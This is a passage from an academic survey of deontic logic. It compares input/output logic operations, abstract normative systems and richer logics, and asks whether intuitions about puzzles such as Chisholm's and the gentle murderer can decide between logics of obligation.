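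The optional properties are also open to doubt. Under norm induction, every derived pair counts as if somebody had enacted it. Parent and van der Torre think this may be true of some branches of case law but is probably too strong in general, and they expect later work to relax this property before the others. Constrained output already fails to satisfy it, since adding a derived duty to tell the neighbours changes the result in Chisholm's example.

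### Comparing logics without sentences

The ten properties presuppose a propositional language with "and", "not" and logical consequence. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues dropped most of this structure in their 2012 paper. They wanted a common framework for several candidates to replace modal logic as the standard in the field. These candidates include input/output logic, Jörg Hansen's theory of imperatives, and an algebraic theory by Lars Lindahl and Jan Odelstad.

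An abstract normative system is a graph. It has a finite list of elements, each with an opposite, and a special element ⊤ that belongs to every situation. A norm is an arrow from one element to another. An element can stand for a proposition such as "there is a fence" or an action such as building one, but the theory doesn't look inside it. The definitions of the operations are the original ones with Cn removed:

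- out1(G,A) = G(A)
- out2(G,A) = ∩{G(V) : A ⊆ V, V complete}
- out3(G,A) = ∩{G(B) : A ⊆ B ⊇ G(B)}
- out4(G,A) = ∩{G(V) : A ⊆ V ⊇ G(V), V complete}

A set is complete here if, for each element, it contains that element or its opposite, or both. Adding an arrow from every element to itself gives the four throughput versions.

Since elements can't be joined by "and", the paper also redefines when a pair follows from a code. A pair is derivable if adding it to the code as a norm doesn't change the output in any situation. In the cottage regulations, owners and non-owners must both have an ID card. Under out2, adding a norm that everybody must have a card changes nothing, so that pair is derivable. Under out1, adding it creates a new obligation when nobody knows who owns the cottage. This definition fits the view that norms don't follow from other norms, because it compares the effects of whole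 codes.

All eight operations stay distinct in this setting, including out2⁺ and out4⁺, because nothing further follows from a pair of opposites. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues recover a fragment of input/output logic by adding a rule that a pair of opposites expands to the whole universe. So out2⁺ and out4⁺ coincide in input/output logic because of how classical logic handles contradictions, not because of anything about norms.

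The abstraction also hides some differences. Without logical consequence, WO has no effect, so Stolpe's operations without WO become the same abstract systems as Makinson and van der Torre's originals. The head of a norm also cannot be a disjunction such as "honour your father or your mother". The number of logics therefore depends partly on the language used to compare them, which is a reason not to give that number too much weight.

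### Could a richer logic replace the family?

Some disagreements between the logics may arise because the codes are incomplete. Suppose one statute contains the norms about both criminal records and company licences, and the only facts are that somebody has committed grand larceny and a company is trading. Out1 and out2 require an entry in the criminal record and a licence, but they don't bar the thief from office. Out3 and out4 bar the thief, but they also require the company to file yearly returns whether or not it ever gets a licence. None of the four gives the right answer for both, so choosing a logic to suit the application doesn't help.

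A richer vocabulary helps. The encoder can use one sentence for "the company holds a licence" and another for "the authority has granted the company a licence", and make the duty to file returns depend on the grant. Trading still triggers the duty to hold a licence, but no norm makes the grant obligatory, so the duty to file returns does not follow. Out3 now bars the thief from office without requiring returns from an unlicensed company. The apparent need for two logics came from a difference in what the norms' conditions meant. Similarly, once the norms for the rescuers mention what the rescuers know, all four operations give the same result about the miners.

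Time can play the same role. In a survey of open problems in the Journal of Applied Logics (2017), Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss a version of Chisholm's puzzle in which Smith ought not to rob Jones, ought to be punished if he does, and ought not to be punished if he doesn't. Since the robbery comes before the punishment, the example is fairly easy to represent in a logic that includes time. They write that making time explicit, or directing the obligations to different people, makes the paradox disappear "in a way".

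The qualification matters because other versions involve neither time nor different people. In one, there ought to be no dog at the cottage, there ought to be a sign if there is a dog, and there ought to be no sign if there isn't. The dog and the sign can be there at the same time, so assigning them times doesn't explain how the norms fit together. A logic with time would still need a way to handle broken norms.

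The classical semantics, based on possible worlds, can also handle more than its critics have assumed. Horty (2014), in *Deontic Modals*, asks why anyone should abandon it, and compares it with a theory of "ought" based on default logic. Finlay and Schroeder (2014), in *Deontic Modality Today*, report that on Horty's analysis it can handle both conflicts and priorities among norms, two of the usual reasons for replacing it. This weakens some arguments for having several logics. But Horty still finds the default theory more promising for one reading of conditional "oughts", and clearly better for reasoning about the priorities themselves, for example when a statute contains a rule about which of its other rules prevail.

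Parent used a two-tiered semantics to try to unify preference-based logics with logics that have explicit norms, which Horty had described as an open problem. But the semantics ranks worlds both by goodness and by normality, and the two rankings need different methods.

Suppose people don't normally eat asparagus but normally do at a certain restaurant. Someone who eats asparagus there conforms to the more specific generalisation, yet the situation is still less normal than one with no restaurant and no asparagus. For obligations, this ranking would be wrong, since following the special rule for asparagus doesn't make a world any worse. The obligations and the generalisations have the same form, so one has to specify which kind each rule is before ranking the worlds. The theory doesn't yet cover priorities among obligations or permissions that work as exceptions.

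Two other proposals build such distinctions into a single framework. Goranko (2020) argues in *How deontic logic ought to be* that normative reasoning combines sentences about propositions, norms and actions, which have different logical properties, and that mixing them formally leads to absurd conclusions. Goranko proposes a "many-sorted" logic that keeps them apart. Farjami (2020) evaluates obligations and permissions against both a set of possible worlds and a set of norms, and gives "if" and "ought" separate roles in a conditional obligation.

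The difference between one logic with many settings and a family of logics is not always clear. The program in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* supports eight output operations and 16 ways of setting up constrained output, and a user could describe it either way. But settings usually apply to a whole code, as they do in that program, whereas a richer vocabulary makes it possible to treat two norms in the same code differently, which is an advantage for a mixed statute.

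Weakening is harder to handle by describing the facts better. Even with better descriptions, one must either give up WO or restrict AND or the order of the derivation steps to keep a conflict from spreading.

### Can examples decide between logics?

Most arguments for or against a rule rely on what people find natural to say about an example, which works where people agree. Parent and van der Torre report a consensus that the norms in Forrester's and Chisholm's puzzles are coherent, so a logic that treats them as a dilemma is wrong.

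For other examples, people disagree about the right answer. When Makinson introduced the dinner invitations in 1999, he wanted to derive the obligations to invite Bob and Carol without the obligation not to invite Alice. Two years later, he and van der Torre treated the example as a choice among three alternatives. They changed the definitions so that exactly this choice was the desired outcome, according to Parent and van der Torre. If the desired answer to a test can change along with the theory, the test provides little independent evidence for it.

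Examples of the same form can also call for different answers. Parent and van der Torre think a version of the cottage regulations can sensibly be read as a dilemma, since an owner with a forbidden fence can either remove it or paint it white. This reading makes no sense for the gentle murderer, because nobody can undo a killing. A supporter of a single logic can reply that the examples differ in their facts, and that a logic that represents which facts are settled can treat both correctly.

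Intuitions about general principles are no more reliable. It sounds plausible that violations "do not come out of the blue", meaning that if you violate a duty in some situation, the duty was already there before the violation was added to the facts. But combined with violation detection, this principle changes the metro rule:

1. If you travel by metro, you ought to hold a ticket.
2. If you travel by metro without a ticket, you ought to hold a ticket, by violation detection.
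3. If you travel by metro or hold a ticket, you ought to hold a ticket, by the new principle.

The last step works because "you travel by metro or hold a ticket, and you hold no ticket" is equivalent to "you travel by metro without a ticket". But someone who stays at home with a ticket in a drawer has no duty to hold it. *Deontic modality based on preference* describes the general difficulty as the "instability of intuition about simple principles". Examples may not select one logic, but the derivation shows that they can still expose a principle that nobody would accept after seeing its consequences.

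We could avoid choosing by intuition if we kept only the principles common to every serious ethical theory. *Deontic Logic and Ethics* (Nair 2021) discusses this idea, the neutrality thesis, by analogy with classical logic. On a common view, logic shouldn't settle disputes between scientific theories. Some logicians even object to classical logic's theorem that something exists, because they think this is a question for science. Likewise, a neutral logic of norms shouldn't settle disputes between ethical theories.

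Nair discusses an example from Michael Zimmerman that shows how much this would exclude. A man's former girlfriend has invited him to her wedding. It would be best if he went and behaved well, and worst if he went and behaved badly. He is able to behave well, but if he accepted, he would behave badly. Philosophers called possibilists say that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best thing he can do. Actualists judge each act by what would happen if he did it. By that test, he ought to accept and behave well, but it isn't true that he ought to accept. Actualists therefore reject WO, and a neutral logic would have to leave it out, whether or not actualism is correct.

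The result might be a single logic that everyone could accept, but it would be so weak that people would have to add rules for almost every application. Nair rejects the neutrality thesis but doesn't claim to have argued fully against it. Nair sees logic as a very abstract theory of reality that has to be judged by all the evidence, including arguments from moral philosophy. If so, the dispute about WO doesn't show that there is no correct logic of obligation, and may only show that a question in ethics is still open.

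This view is more convincing for morality than for enacted codes. If a legislature requires two things in one norm, it can decide whether doing only one counts as partial compliance. Two legislatures can decide this differently without either being mistaken. For such codes, the logic has to fit what the lawmakers meant, which supports the claim about use.

### The comparison with nonmonotonic logic

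Parent and van der Torre suggest that logicians may have been wrong to look for a single logic of norms. Ordinary reasoning about the world in terms of sets, relations and functions has a unique first-order logic, while nonmonotonic reasoning, where new information can remove earlier conclusions, has a family of methods. They think normative reasoning may be closer to nonmonotonic reasoning.

The two fields face similar choices, such as whether to adopt a bold or a cautious reading when rules conflict. Piazza and Sabatini make a universal claim about this choice, since they think the bold policy is "not merely permissible but necessary" for norms. But the bold policy gives little help to someone deciding which of two incompatible orders to obey.

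Parent's examples about the patient and the student provide stronger evidence for the claim about use. Both examples have the same facts and the same ranking of rules, but the patient ought not to have chemotherapy, while the student is probably an adult. A single procedure can't give both answers unless it treats norms and generalisations differently. Researchers can test several logics on the same examples, as Benzmüller and colleagues do with LogiKEy.

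Even so, the comparison doesn't establish that no logic of norms is correct for all purposes. Nonmonotonic logic may have a family of methods because it covers several kinds of reasoning, or because nobody has yet found a general theory of them. The contrast with classical logic is also weaker than it seems, since intuitionists reject some classical laws. Classical logic nevertheless has many test cases to support it, because mathematicians overwhelmingly agree about which proofs are valid. Deontic logicians agree to a similar extent about the gentle murderer and Chisholm's neighbour, but not about the example of whom to invite to dinner.
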